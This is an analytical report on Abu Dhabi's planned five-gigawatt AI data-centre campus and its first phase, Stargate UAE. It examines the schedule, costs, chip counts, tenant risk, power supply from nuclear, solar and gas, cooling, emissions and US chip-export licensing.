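Public evidence suggests that the first 200 MW was not yet running in early December 2026. Epoch AI's entry, updated on 18 November, still listed the site as under construction, with no computing power in use. But Epoch's latest image was a year old, so it could have missed an unannounced start in one of the two buildings.

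OpenAI promised the 200 MW for 2026, without naming a month, in its May 2025 announcement, *Introducing Stargate UAE*. UAE Preferred's *Stargate UAE on track for 2026 launch* later gave the third quarter. By June officials expected it before the end of the year, according to TradeArabia's *Largest AI campus outside of US to open in Abu Dhabi* (2026), and in September Khazna promised the fourth quarter. The project has slipped by about a quarter from its most ambitious date, a short delay for a building of this kind, especially in a country at war. Khazna could still meet the original promise of 2026 by opening in December.

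The opening is probably near. By October 2025 Khazna had ordered all the equipment with long delivery times, according to The National's *Stargate UAE progress* (2025). The first shipment of Nvidia chips for the campus reached the UAE in May 2026, Hancock reports. Epoch AI forecast that both buildings would be operating by December, partly by comparing them with a similar data centre in Ajman, though the Ajman project is more than a year late.

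The amount of power the site draws would be a better measure of progress than the date of the opening announcement. An operator can declare a data centre open with only a few rows of computers running, then take months to install and test the rest.

Khazna's chief executive, Hassan Al Naqbi, said in October 2025 that the company would finish the whole gigawatt, in five phases, within three years. Epoch AI's central estimate is earlier, January 2028, but it assumes that work on the remaining eight buildings began soon after the 2025 satellite image. Epoch AI allows about a year and a half for each building. If Khazna can build eight at once as quickly as it built two, it could start them as late as April 2027 and still meet Al Naqbi's deadline.

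OpenAI's commitment is harder to judge. It has cut back its plans for other foreign Stargate sites and dropped the brand from newer projects, according to *مشروعات مراكز البيانات الخليجية تمضي قدماً رغم مخاطر الحرب* (2026), a Bloomberg report in the Saudi business newspaper Al-Eqtisadiah. The campus has reportedly stopped using the Stargate name for its first phase too. A new name need not change the project's size, but the cuts elsewhere indicate that OpenAI is willing to shrink an announced project when its needs or finances change. A spokesman said OpenAI continues to make good progress in the UAE. It also has a stronger reason to continue there than at most foreign sites, because Abu Dhabi's funds invest in the company.

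### Whether $30 billion pays for one gigawatt or five

Press reports often put the cost of the project at $30 billion, but they disagree about what that figure covers. Hancock gives it as the cost of the entire campus, while Reuters, in The Straits Times, gives it as the cost of Stargate UAE, which is a fifth the size of the campus.

Reuters is almost certainly right that the $30 billion covers one gigawatt rather than all five. Spread over five gigawatts, it would come to $6 billion a gigawatt, well below the $10 billion at the bottom of Alexander's range. Epoch AI estimates $7.6 billion for the first 200 MW and $37.9 billion for the full gigawatt, including the chips. Those estimates are somewhat higher than Reuters' figure but of the same order.

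The whole campus would therefore cost about $150 billion at Reuters' rate, or $190 billion at Epoch AI's. A 15% return on $150 billion would be $22.5 billion a year, more than a quarter of the value of 3 million barrels of oil a day at $70 a barrel. To earn that return, the owners would have to collect far more than $22.5 billion a year in rent and fees, because they would also need to replace the chips every few years.

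Abu Dhabi has not visibly raised such sums for the campus. Khazna secured a $2.62 billion financing facility for its growth in the UAE and abroad, according to w.media's *Khazna Data Centers plans over 1GW Hyperscale global capacity increase by 2030*. At $10 billion a gigawatt, that would pay for about 260 MW of buildings with few or no chips. The facility is enough for a first phase, and G42 and its state backers can add more, but most of the money for the remaining phases still has to be raised.

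### From megawatts to chips

Nvidia sells the GB300, the system chosen for the first phase, in racks. Each rack is a cabinet with 72 AI processors, and it draws about 140 kilowatts when busy. The number of processors that 200 MW can run is therefore:

200,000 kW ÷ 140 kW per rack ≈ 1,430 racks

1,430 racks × 72 processors ≈ 103,000 processors

This agrees with a Reuters estimate of about 100,000 chips, which EnterpriseAM reported in May 2025. It also agrees with Epoch AI's figure of 253,000 H100-equivalents, because a GB300 processor performs about two and a half times as many basic operations a second as an H100.

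The calculation assumes that all 200 MW goes to the computers. Data centres also need power for cooling, especially in a place as hot as Abu Dhabi. If the 200 MW had to cover the whole site, and cooling and other losses took 30 watts for every 100 watts of computing, only 154 MW would be left for the racks, enough for about 79,000 processors. Epoch AI counts the 200 MW as IT power, meaning power for the computers alone, but developers often quote a figure without saying whether it covers just the computers or the whole site.

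One gigawatt would power about 514,000 Nvidia processors in GB300 racks, since each accounts for nearly two kilowatts of a rack's power. Some published estimates are too high, such as the IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog's figure of roughly a million top-end Nvidia processors per gigawatt. The full five gigawatts would power about 2.6 million processors, more than five years' supply at the 500,000 chips a year that Washington provisionally agreed to allow the whole country.

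Later phases will probably use newer chips that do more computing per watt. Epoch AI expects the full gigawatt to provide eight times the computing of the first phase with five times the power. If G42 had not already bought the chips, a delay would do less harm than it seems, because a building that opened a year late could use better ones. As chips improve, the first 100,000 processors will look old by the time Khazna finishes the site.

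### Colossus 2 and Saudi Arabia's Humain

In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated in *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* that the largest operating AI data centre, Colossus 2, which Elon Musk's xAI built in and around Memphis, Tennessee, had about 946 MW of IT power. The first phase in Abu Dhabi would be about a fifth of that size, all of Stargate UAE would be slightly larger than Colossus 2 was in September, and the full five-gigawatt campus would be more than five times as large.

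Comparing a plan for 2028 with a site that was running in 2026 makes the plan look more impressive than it is, because American companies will keep building in the meantime. A gigawatt will probably be an ordinary size for a leading AI site by the time Abu Dhabi has one. The Commerce Department more modestly describes the campus as the largest outside the United States, but a neighbouring country is competing with the UAE for that position.

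Humain wants to build more than six gigawatts of computing capacity in Saudi Arabia and says it is on schedule despite the war, according to Al-Eqtisadiah. In May 2025 it planned only one gigawatt over five years, split equally between AMD and Nvidia systems, beginning with an order for 18,000 Nvidia GB300 processors, Patel and colleagues report. That order fills 250 racks and needs about 35 MW.

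Humain's first AMD systems are already serving customers. AMD, Cisco and Humain plan to add up to 250 MW from 2027 and to reach up to one gigawatt by 2030 through a joint venture, according to Evertiq's *AMD Instinct AI infrastructure goes live in Saudi Arabia* (2026). With the 500 MW of Nvidia systems, the total would be about 1.5 GW, so three-quarters of the six-gigawatt plan would have to come from other projects.

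Humain is also short of money. It hopes to raise an initial $2.5 billion from Saudi and foreign investors. At $30 billion a gigawatt, that would pay for 83 MW, or about 280 MW if Humain borrowed 70% of the cost. Saudi Arabia and the UAE each have a first phase of a few hundred megawatts at most and an announced total many times larger. Saudi Arabia has more land and people, while the UAE began earlier and has a much more experienced developer in Khazna. They will also seek many of the same American tenants.

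### The risk of buildings without tenants

Winston Ma, a New York University professor who invests in AI, told Bloomberg that Gulf funds can build and power data centres. But he said the projects could end up as high-tech property without servers unless Western hyperscalers make long-term commitments and American rules become clear. He expects the hyperscalers to hedge by spreading their data centres differently around the world.

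Once its chips are installed, an AI data centre without customers loses money much faster than an empty office building. Suppose that chips and related equipment make up $20 billion of the $30 billion cost of a gigawatt and are worth nothing after five years. They would lose $4 billion in value a year, or about $11 million a day, whether or not anybody used them. An owner can reduce this risk by ordering chips only after a customer has signed. If no customer signs, the owner still has a building with a good power supply.

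American restrictions on who may use the campus make empty space harder to fill. G42 can offer it only to American hyperscalers and approved cloud companies, a small group whose members can all build elsewhere, while a landlord in most countries could offer it to any paying company, including a Chinese one.

Khazna replied that it had seen no slowdown in customers' demand or confidence because of recent events in the region. It has a strong incentive to say so, since it needs tenants and lenders, but its view has some independent support. Al-Eqtisadiah reported that a large private equity group expects demand for Gulf data centres to keep growing and is looking for some to buy and resell. In the same report, a managing director at FTI Capital Advisors, which advises data centre operators in the region, said local investors were undeterred. Some foreign investors were proceeding at almost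 the same pace, while others preferred to wait.

Hyperscalers' decisions are better evidence than investors' opinions, and so far they suggest caution more than retreat. Amazon announced during the war that it would provide up to 50 MW in Saudi Arabia by 2028, and Microsoft confirmed that it would open its Saudi data centres to customers in November 2026. Both are staying in the Gulf, but Amazon's 50 MW is about 1% of the Abu Dhabi campus's intended size. Microsoft's 200 MW order from Khazna is larger, but it predates the war.

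Khazna can limit the damage because it builds in stages. In the last satellite image, it had started only two of the ten buildings that Stargate UAE needs, and those two have a customer. The risk will grow if it starts the other eight, or the remaining four gigawatts, before anyone has signed for them. When OpenAI announced the project in 2025, the companies had not finalised anything beyond the first 200 MW. A lease of ten or fifteen years on the rest of the gigawatt would resolve most of Ma's objection for Stargate UAE, as long as OpenAI could pay the rent. OpenAI had trouble raising money in November, so a lender would probably also want a second tenant or a state guarantee.

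Abu Dhabi could also fill the campus by having ADNOC, the government and the emirate's other companies rent computing capacity from G42. This would be ordinary business if they needed the capacity and paid a market price. Otherwise, Abu Dhabi would be using oil income to make the campus look successful.

### Engineers, network links and customers

A hub needs people who can build things with the computers as well as keep them running. Rod Solaimani, who heads OpenAI's policy work in the region, said that the Gulf combines capital, energy, computing and ambition on a rare scale. But in Al Bayan's *«أوبن إيه آي»: منطقة الشرق الأوسط تستثمر بقوة في مراكز البيانات* (2026), he added that the Gulf still has to build the skills, safeguards and institutions to use them responsibly, and that the number of chips installed would be the wrong measure of success. OpenAI itself plans to use about 100,000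 of those chips.

Microsoft has promised to train one million people in the UAE by 2027, about one in eleven residents. Most of them will presumably learn to use AI at work, which is useful but does not make them engineers. Microsoft's engineering development centre in Abu Dhabi should add more specialists, though it will also compete for them with G42 and local start-ups. The AI university trains researchers in Abu Dhabi, but it also opened a laboratory in Silicon Valley in 2025, EnterpriseAM reported. That was a sensible way to reach people who would not move to Abu Dhabi, and it suggests that there were many of them.

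The UAE is unusually good at attracting skilled foreign workers because it does not tax wages and offers some of them ten-year visas. This helps it staff data centres, since a gigawatt site needs hundreds or a few thousand technicians, many of whom can learn on the job. These incentives are less effective at attracting the best AI researchers, who can earn very high salaries in California and want to work near one another.

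Network links are less of a problem than staffing, though they also give the campus less of an advantage than officials suggest. The Commerce Department said that nearly half of the world's population lives within 3,200 kilometres of the UAE, close enough for fast service. Light travels through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres a second, so a round trip from Mumbai takes roughly 20 milliseconds to Abu Dhabi, compared with about 130 to the east coast of the United States. This saves the user about a tenth of a second on an answer that may take the model ten seconds to write. The difference matters for live speech and for controlling machines, but for most other work customers would care more about the price.

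Distance from the campus also doesn't show who will buy its services. Peng Xiao estimated that the campus could reach four billion people, about half of the world's population. The National reported his estimate without a method, but it presumably comes from the same circle on the map. EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* points out that G42's announcement of Stargate UAE includes no export revenue forecast or named overseas customers. Countries inside the circle may also want to keep their data at home, as the UAE does with ADNOC's.

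OpenAI's user base in the UAE tripled in the year to November 2025, according to Middle East AI News (2026). Since August 2026 OpenAI has offered business customers there the option of having their prompts and files processed entirely on chips inside the country, which it had previously offered only in the United States and Europe. The option became available before Khazna's date for the campus's first 200 MW, so OpenAI must be using other data centres. ADNOC's agents could therefore start running in the UAE even if the campus opened late.

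The government is also a large potential customer, since it wants AI agents to run half of its operations by about April 2028. Oracle's chairman, Larry Ellison, said the full gigawatt would be enough to connect every government agency and commercial institution in the UAE to the world's most advanced models. This is easy to believe, because if each of the first phase's 100,000 processors produced 1,000 tokens a second (a token is about three-quarters of a word), they could write about 590,000 words a day for each of the country's 11 million people. Agents use far more tokens than chatbots, and OpenAI could also use the chips to train new models. But even heavy local use would be unlikely to fill the first gigawatt, let alone all five.

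G42 has begun to look for buyers abroad through its cloud company, Core42. Core42 and the telecoms operator e& offer computing on chips in the UAE to organisations there and abroad, according to Telecompaper's *E& UAE and Core42 offer Sovereign AI Compute*. A foreign bank or ministry that signed up would be the first real example of the intelligence exports Xiao has in mind.

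## How far cheap and plentiful energy helps

A bank or ministry can rent AI computing in dozens of countries, so Abu Dhabi must give customers a reason to choose it. Officials usually cite energy. In May 2026 Sultan Al Jaber told the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, that "the AI race is an electron race", according to The Circuit's *UAE boosting use of AI in physical world*. He argued that countries with reliable, affordable power and the ability to add more would have a major advantage.

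Sam Altman made a similar point at ADIPEC when he was asked to name the one challenge he faces and answered "Energy", according to IT Business Net's *What Abu Dhabi Heard When Sam Altman Said One Word About Energy* (2026). He expects more efficient models, and robots that improve chip factories and assemble racks of computers, to lower almost every other cost of AI. But he said "atoms are still atoms", so physical power will be "the very dominant factor" in what AI costs and how much of it people can have.

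Both men gain if others believe this, since Al Jaber sells energy and Altman was asking an energy-rich state for money. But demand is growing. The International Energy Agency reported that data centres used about 485 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2025, 17% more than the year before, and expects them to use about 950 TWh in 2030.

The UAE claims to have both cheap power and spare generating capacity. A country can have one without the other, for example if its spare plants run on expensive fuel.

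### What would power the campus

The US State Department said the finished campus would use nuclear, solar and gas power, according to MEED's *US and UAE agree 5GW artificial intelligence campus*. The nuclear power would come from Barakah, a plant in the far west of Abu Dhabi with four reactors totalling 5.6 GW. Alexander estimates that Barakah cost about $28 billion, or $5 million a megawatt, less than a third of the cost per megawatt of the newest American reactor. Running 90% of the time, Barakah generates about 44 TWh a year, almost exactly what a five-gigawatt campus would use at full load.

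But homes and factories already use Barakah's power. The plant met 20% of the UAE's electricity demand in 2024, while gas supplied about 71% of the country's electricity, according to the legal guide Chambers' *Power Generation, Transmission and Distribution 2026* (2026). If Abu Dhabi assigned Barakah's power to the campus, its current users would need another supply, most likely gas. The campus's operators could then report that it ran on nuclear power, even though gas plants elsewhere were burning more fuel. New reactors would avoid this, but the first one at Barakah took eight years to build, and the start of procurement for the next phase could slip by a year or two, according to MEED's *AI accelerates UAE power generation projects sector* (2025).

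The largest new supply intended for data centres is a solar plant with batteries. Masdar is building it with Emirates Water and Electricity Company (EWEC), the state company that buys Abu Dhabi's power. Masdar says that 5.2 GW of solar panels and 19 gigawatt-hours (GWh) of batteries will deliver a steady 1 GW day and night from 2027. Mishra (2025) reported in *UAE breaks ground on Dh22bn solar and battery storage project* that construction began in October 2025 at a cost of $5.99 billion. According to Alexander, Abu Dhabi originally planned to use the plant to make hydrogen and ammonia for export.

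The project needs more than five gigawatts of panels to deliver one gigawatt because the sun is weak or absent for most of the day. Averaged over day and night, desert panels typically produce about a quarter of their rated output:

5.2 GW × 24 hours × 25% ≈ 31 GWh a day

Supplying a steady gigawatt takes 24 GWh a day, which leaves about 7 GWh for losses and weaker sunshine. Around midday the panels supply the customers and charge the batteries. After sunset the batteries can supply a gigawatt for up to 19 hours, enough for any night of the year. Two dusty or cloudy days in a row could still empty them.

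A gas plant at Al Dhafra is to cover such days. MEES reports that the 1 GW plant will cost $980 million and open in 2027. It is an open-cycle plant, a simple gas turbine that starts quickly but wastes the heat in its exhaust. MEED's *Abu Dhabi moves ahead with AI power plants* (2024) cites an industry source who said Abu Dhabi designed it as backup for the solar project. Zawya reports that EWEC and the gas plant's owner, the state utility TAQA, say both projects will supply AI data centres. Together, the projects amount to one gigawatt of steady solar power with gas backup, rather than two gigawatts of cheap power, unless TAQA runs the gas plant all the time and pays for the extra fuel.

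| Plant | Capacity | Cost | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barakah (nuclear) | 5.6 GW | About $28 billion | Running |
| Masdar and EWEC's solar and batteries | 1 GW, steady | $6 billion | Due in 2027 |
| Al Dhafra (gas) | 1 GW | $1 billion | Due in 2027 |
| Taweelah C (gas) | 2.5 GW | – | Out to tender in April 2025 |
| Al Nouf (gas) | 3.3 GW | – | Screening bidders in April 2025 |

MEED reports that Abu Dhabi's power programme for AI has a budget of $9.8 billion. About $2.8 billion of that should be left for the grid after paying for the solar project and Al Dhafra. Neither plant will be ready in time if Khazna opens the first 200 MW of Stargate UAE in December 2026, but existing plants can supply that much, which is only about 1% of the country's average demand.

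The full five-gigawatt campus, running all year, would add about 25% to the UAE's electricity use. The consultancy Wood Mackenzie, cited by Chambers, estimates that the country used 173 TWh in 2025, which averages nearly 20 GW. Demand peaks on summer afternoons, when air conditioners work hardest. If the peak is one and a half times the average, it is about 30 GW, and the campus would raise it by a sixth. The peak determines how many plants Abu Dhabi has to build. Many gas plants stand idle in January and could supply a large data centre without new construction, but in August they could not.

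Wood Mackenzie doesn't expect the campus to be close to full operation by 2030. It forecasts that UAE data centres will use a little over 6 TWh that year, up from about 3 TWh in 2025, an increase equivalent to about 340 MW running round the clock. At full load, Stargate UAE's first 200 MW and Microsoft's separate 200 MW would exceed that increase, even without the other 800 MW that Khazna wants to finish by October 2028. So the consultancy expects either long delays or computers running well below capacity. According to Chambers, data centres could take a far larger share of demand and might require more gas turbines.

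The government's plans for clean power don't cover the full campus either. The energy minister, Suhail Al Mazrouei, expects more than 22 GW of clean capacity by 2031, and the country had 6.8 GW of renewables at the end of 2024, according to The National (2025). If the target includes Barakah, it implies less than 10 GW of new capacity, nearly all of it solar, which would generate about 21 TWh a year, half of what the campus would need. The week after G42 and OpenAI announced Stargate UAE, The National (2025) reported that Al Mazrouei had called the growth in demand from data centres "overwhelming", even for the UAE.

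### What cheaper electricity saves

The value of a lower price is easy to calculate. A one-gigawatt site running all year uses 8.76 TWh, or 8.76 billion kilowatt-hours (kWh), the unit on household bills. If power costs three US cents less per kWh than elsewhere:

8.76 billion kWh × $0.03 ≈ $263 million a year

Three cents per kWh is a reasonable guess at the gap, perhaps a generous one. Masdar calls the price of its round-the-clock power "globally competitive" but doesn't give a number. Recovering $5.99 billion over 25 years at 7% interest would cost $514 million a year, or about 6 cents per kWh before maintenance. American factories paid an average of between 8 and 9 cents in 2025. Owners of expensive chips want to run them day and night, so they need round-the-clock power. Writers on Gulf energy often cite much lower prices. Alexander mentions a Saudi solar plant that will sell power at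 1.1 cents, but that price is only for power when the sun shines.

How much $263 million matters depends on what the site costs each year. The estimates below assume that chips and related equipment make up two-thirds of the construction cost and wear out or become obsolete in five years, and that buildings last twenty years.

| Estimate for one gigawatt | Total cost | Yearly cost of chips and buildings | Power saving as a share |
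|---|---|---|---|
| Alexander, low | $10 billion | $1.5 billion | 18% |
| Alexander, high | $20 billion | $3 billion | 9% |
| Reuters, for Stargate UAE | $30 billion | $4.5 billion | 6% |
| Epoch AI, for Stargate UAE | $37.9 billion | $5.7 billion | 5% |

The two estimates for Stargate UAE itself are more relevant, and they put the saving at 5% or 6%. Even these overstate the benefit of cheap electricity, because they leave out the return investors want. A 10% return on $30 billion adds $3 billion a year to the cost, which reduces the saving to 3.5% of the total. A company that got its chips 6% cheaper, or used them for a few more hours a week, would do about as well as one that moved to Abu Dhabi for the electricity.

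Altman was talking about the future, so these sums don't contradict him. If robots and better factories cut the cost of the chips in a one-gigawatt site from $20 billion to $2 billion, the chips and buildings would cost $900 million a year. Electricity at 9 cents a kilowatt-hour would cost $788 million, and a three-cent discount would be worth 29% of the cost of the chips and buildings. Cheap power would then attract data centres as it now attracts aluminium smelters. It doesn't yet, mainly because of Nvidia's prices.

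### Why speed of connection may matter more

At the prices assumed for Stargate UAE, idle chips lose about $11 million in value a day. Electricity that is three cents per kilowatt-hour cheaper saves about $1.3 billion over the chips' five-year life, which is what they lose in about four months of sitting idle. A company with chips but no power would therefore do better to pay the extra three cents for all five years if that let it start at least five months earlier.

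American developers often face much longer delays than that. Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that US power plants completed in 2023 had typically taken almost five years from applying for a grid connection to starting operation. Dominion Energy, the utility that serves the huge cluster of data centres in northern Virginia, warned in 2024 that the largest new data centres might wait up to seven years to be connected.

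Local opposition adds to the delay. Campaigners have blocked or delayed dozens of American data centres worth tens of billions of dollars, Alexander reports. Many fear higher electricity bills, with some reason. A Carnegie Mellon project estimated that data centres may raise electricity prices by 8% nationally and by up to 25% in the areas where they are most concentrated. The UAE government controls household prices and tolerates little protest, so a new data centre creates no such pressure there. The state pays for the extra power plants, rather than households through their bills.

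Abu Dhabi also needs far fewer organisations to agree on its electricity supply than the United States does. EWEC forecasts demand, plans capacity, buys power and decides which plants run, according to Chambers. In the United States, utilities, regional grid operators, state regulators and private developers share these tasks. EWEC could therefore sign a 24-year contract for Al Dhafra's output in April 2025, with the plant due to open two years later. Karen Young, an energy researcher at Columbia University, told MEED that state-owned assets and purchase contracts give the UAE a capacity that will be difficult to replicate in other markets.

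The American waiting times overstate the UAE's lead, however, because developers can avoid the queue by generating power on site. In 2024 xAI built its first Memphis data centre in about four months, using on-site gas turbines to supplement the grid. Such power usually costs more, but the sums above suggest that an AI company should be willing to pay for it. This approach is limited by the supply of turbines, and Al Jaber pointed to a shortage of them in November 2025, according to The National's *Adnoc calls for 'massive' investment in energy to fuel global data centres* (2025). The shortage would also slow Abu Dhabi's next gas plants, although a state buyer that plans years ahead can order early.

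Solar panels with batteries need no turbines and can be running within a year or two, according to an article in The National (2025). Masdar's project will take somewhat longer. In May 2026 the Chinese manufacturer Sungrow announced an order for 7.5 GWh of batteries, about two-fifths of the project's total (Sungrow, 2026). The order shows that work continued during the war, but also that Masdar was still arranging major supplies about a year before the deadline. The panels also come from Chinese companies, MEED reports. American developers pay heavy tariffs on the same equipment, which gives Abu Dhabi a cost advantage separate from its sunny climate.

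Nuclear power will not help American data centres soon. Andrew Chien, a computer scientist at the University of Chicago, told Fortune (2025) that the United States could add less than a gigawatt of nuclear capacity before 2030, while OpenAI's projects called for up to 17 gigawatts. The Barakah nuclear plant gives the UAE a head start, but only if the country finds other power for the plant's current customers.

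Connecting a data center to power quickly also matters less if other parts of the project are late. Abu Dhabi may still have to wait for the computers, because American officials must first approve their export.

### Desert heat and water

Nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, which is harder to remove when the air outside is 45°C. Engineers measure a site's overhead with a ratio called power usage effectiveness, the power the whole site draws divided by the power that reaches its computers. A ratio of 1 would mean that all the power reaches the computers. The average is about 1.8 in the Gulf and 1.54 worldwide, according to figures Alexander cites from the Uptime Institute, an industry body.

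At those averages, a gigawatt of computers would need 1.8 GW of power in the Gulf and 1.54 GW elsewhere. With power at 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in the Gulf and 9 cents elsewhere, the Gulf operator would save $268 million a year. It would save $405 million if its cooling were as efficient as the world average, so the heat cancels about a third of the savings from cheaper power. New AI data centres should be much more efficient than either average, because they pump liquid past the chips instead of blowing cold air through the room. Alexander also notes that Singapore became a data centre hub despite its climate.

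Heat is a bigger problem for peak electricity demand than for annual use. A data centre needs the most cooling on the same August afternoons as homes and offices, so the campus would draw the most power when other demand is also highest. Solar panels help in the afternoon but not on hot evenings, when air conditioners are still running.

Evaporative cooling can reduce electricity use, but the UAE has little fresh water and makes most of its drinking water from seawater. Evaporating a litre of water removes about 0.67 kWh of heat, so a site would need to evaporate about 36,000 cubic metres a day to remove a gigawatt of heat. That is about as much water as 70,000 residents use at 500 litres each. A modern desalination plant would need only about 5 MW of power to produce it, so water is unlikely to make the campus unaffordable. The campus would still need either extra desalination plants and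 pipelines or cooling systems that reuse water but draw more electricity. A city that drinks desalinated water also has few other sources if the plants stop.

### Gas for data centres or for export

The UAE is expanding its gas production partly to meet such demand. On 2 November 2026, the day it signed with OpenAI, ADNOC also gave final approval to invest in Ruwais Diyab, a project to extract gas from rock that does not release it easily. Production should start in 2029 at 345 million cubic feet a day, or about 3.6 billion cubic metres a year, according to a summary of ADNOC's announcement in Enerdata's *ADNOC reaches FID on 3.6 bcm/year Ruwais Diyab gas project* (2026). The field should produce for 25 years and could eventually reach a billion cubic feet a day, according to MEED's *Adnoc awards contract for Ruwais Diyab unconventional gas* (2026). China's Jereh Group won the $1.7 billion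 contract to design, build and operate the facilities.

In July ADNOC had approved a larger investment of $6.2 billion to develop gas at the offshore Umm Shaif field, according to Oil & Gas 360's *ADNOC approves $6.2-billion FID for Umm Shaif Gas Cap development offshore UAE* (2026). Neither project is only for data centres, but both would make it easier to supply them with energy.

An efficient gas plant, which uses its exhaust heat to drive a second turbine, turns about 55% of the energy in gas into electricity. It would burn about 1.5 billion cubic metres of gas to supply one gigawatt for a year. Ruwais Diyab's initial output could fuel a little over two gigawatts, or less after ADNOC removes liquids and impurities from the raw gas. A five-gigawatt campus that ran entirely on gas would need about twice the project's initial output.

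The UAE does not have that gas to spare. It imports gas from Qatar through the Dolphin pipeline, which has typically carried around 2 billion cubic feet a day, twice what Ruwais Diyab might produce at its largest. It also exports liquefied natural gas (LNG), which is gas cooled to a liquid for shipping. ADNOC is building another export plant at Ruwais with a capacity of 9.6 million tonnes a year. The plant will need about 13 billion cubic metres of gas a year, far more than the campus. Factories and desalination plants also need gas, and ADNOC injects it into its oilfields to maintain pressure.

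Competition for gas means the electricity may not really be cheap. Gulf governments have traditionally sold gas to power producers well below the market price, as Alexander says, though he adds that it also costs little to produce. Suppose ADNOC sells gas to a power plant for $2 per million British thermal units, the usual trading unit, but could earn $6 after costs by exporting it. An efficient plant uses about 0.0062 units per kWh, so ADNOC would forgo about 2.5 cents per kWh, or $217 million a year for a one-gigawatt site.

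With these invented but plausible prices, most of the three-cent advantage would be revenue that ADNOC had given up. An American hyperscaler would have low energy bills, but Abu Dhabi as a whole would gain much less than one might expect from those bills. The emirate might accept this to attract tenants, just as other governments offer tax breaks to data centres. When ships cannot safely leave the Gulf, ADNOC loses no export revenue by supplying data centres with gas it could not have shipped. Solar power does not involve this loss either, because sunlight cannot be shipped abroad.

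### Carbon emissions

An efficient gas plant supplying one gigawatt all year emits about 3.2 million tonnes of carbon dioxide. A five-gigawatt campus running on gas alone would emit 16 million tonnes a year, about 8% of the UAE's current emissions. The actual figure should be lower because of the solar project, but how much lower depends on what Abu Dhabi builds to supply the other four gigawatts.

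Masdar says its solar project will avoid 5.7 million tonnes of emissions a year. Divided by the project's 8.76 TWh of annual output, that is 650 grams per kWh, whereas an efficient gas plant emits about 370 grams and a simple gas turbine around 550. Masdar appears to have assumed that an unusually dirty plant would otherwise have supplied the power. If the project supplies new data centres, it prevents an increase in emissions rather than reducing current ones.

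The UAE has promised to reach net zero by 2050, removing as much greenhouse gas as it emits, but Ruwais Diyab is due to produce gas until about 2054. The two plans are compatible only if power plants capture their carbon, or if customers abroad burn the gas and their countries count the emissions. According to Chambers, EWEC is planning the Al Nouf plant with carbon capture in mind, but this will reduce emissions only once the equipment is installed and running.

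Emissions may also affect sales. Microsoft has promised to remove more carbon than it emits by 2030, and other hyperscalers have their own climate targets. The Masdar project lets Abu Dhabi offer them steady solar power, which a gas-fired site in Texas cannot. At about $6 billion per steady gigawatt, repeating the project for the whole campus would cost $30 billion, a fifth of the likely cost of the data centres. Abu Dhabi also has enough desert for the several hundred square kilometres of panels. Since neither money nor land would prevent a mostly solar campus, choosing more gas would reflect what ADNOC wants to sell and how quickly EWEC wants the power.

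### Selling power to data centres abroad

Abu Dhabi can also profit from AI's demand for electricity without attracting data centres. For example, Masdar and XRG's agreement to develop energy projects for Microsoft covers the company's data centres around the world, according to Middle East AI News' *ADNOC, Microsoft expand AI and energy partnership*. Masdar, which is owned by TAQA, ADNOC and Mubadala, has developed or invested in projects with a combined capacity of more than 50 GW in over 40 countries, and aims for 100 GW by 2030. XRG also invests in gas and chemicals.

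Such a business usually depends on a power purchase agreement, a contract in which a customer promises to buy electricity at a set price for perhaps fifteen or twenty years. With that contract, a developer can borrow most of the construction cost from a bank, build the plant and repay the loan from sales. A hyperscaler is an ideal customer because it uses power all day and is very unlikely to go bankrupt. The plant can feed the grid that serves the data centre instead of supplying it directly, and the hyperscaler can count the output against its own use.

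The profits are steady but small compared with oil revenue. If Masdar built a second $6 billion solar and battery plant in another country, borrowed three-quarters of the money and earned 12% a year on the rest, it would make $180 million a year. That is less than the UAE takes in from a single day's oil sales, which is about $210 million at 3 million barrels and $70 a barrel. Masdar would need dozens of such plants, and heavy borrowing, before selling electricity for AI made a noticeable difference to the state's income.

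Another advantage of the foreign business is that it does not depend on chips reaching the Gulf, and it would survive if American companies decided to build only at home. Masdar already owns half of Terra-Gen, an American wind and solar company. ADQ's share of the $25 billion power venture with Energy Capital Partners could reach $12.5 billion, according to Alexander. XRG can also profit from gas, and Al Jaber has encouraged buyers to expect a long future for it. He said in January 2026 that oil and gas would still meet more than 70% of future energy demand, according to World Oil's *ADNOC CEO signals hydrocarbons’ role in powering AI growth* (2026). That figure covers all uses of energy, including cars and factories, so it doesn't show how data centres will get their power.

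The two ways of profiting conflict. According to OGN, Al Jaber told an audience in Washington in June 2025 that the United States alone might need 50 to 150 GW of new capacity by 2030, and presented a roadmap for meeting that demand that he had prepared with XRG, MGX and the Atlantic Council. XRG, as an energy investor, and MGX, as an owner of data centres, would both gain from an American building boom. But the best argument for putting a data centre in Abu Dhabi is that American developers cannot get power quickly enough, and every plant XRG or Masdar helps to open in the United States weakens that argument.

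## Permission from Washington to buy chips and use models

Abu Dhabi can build power stations and data centres on its own authority, but it needs the US government's permission to buy the best AI chips. Nvidia and AMD design those chips in the United States, and American export law applies to them even when a factory in Taiwan makes them for a buyer in the Gulf. The permission is called an export licence, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, decides which sales need one. The UAE has no good substitute, because Huawei, the main Chinese supplier, makes weaker chips in smaller numbers, and buying them would put the American supply at risk.

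OpenAI's models are American too, so ADNOC's project depends on Washington for software as well as hardware.

### From a cap to licence-free chips

The US Bureau of Industry and Security has required licences for advanced chips going to the UAE since late 2023 (17 November, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring). In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued a broader rule that sorted countries into three groups. It put the UAE in the middle group and limited it to the equivalent of about 50,000 Nvidia H100 chips through 2027, not counting chips that the largest American cloud companies installed there under separate allowances.

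The Trump administration withdrew that rule on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, and negotiated a far higher limit. Fortune (2025) reported that the draft deal would let the UAE import 500,000 of the most advanced chips a year until 2027, with a fifth set aside for G42. If G42 used its whole share for GB300s, which are about two and a half times as fast as H100s, it would get five times as much computing power in one year as the Biden limit allowed in three.

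The licences came slowly. In October 2025 BIS approved sales of Nvidia chips worth billions of dollars, the first major step under the agreement, according to Middle East AI News' *US approves billions in Nvidia UAE sales*. But the approval covered only American companies such as Oracle, and Semafor's *G42 leans on security in US chip talks* called this a setback for the UAE's ambition to own and export AI products. In November G42 got a licence for the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s, according to the Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*. Those chips would use about 68 MW, a third of the capacity of OpenAI's first phase.

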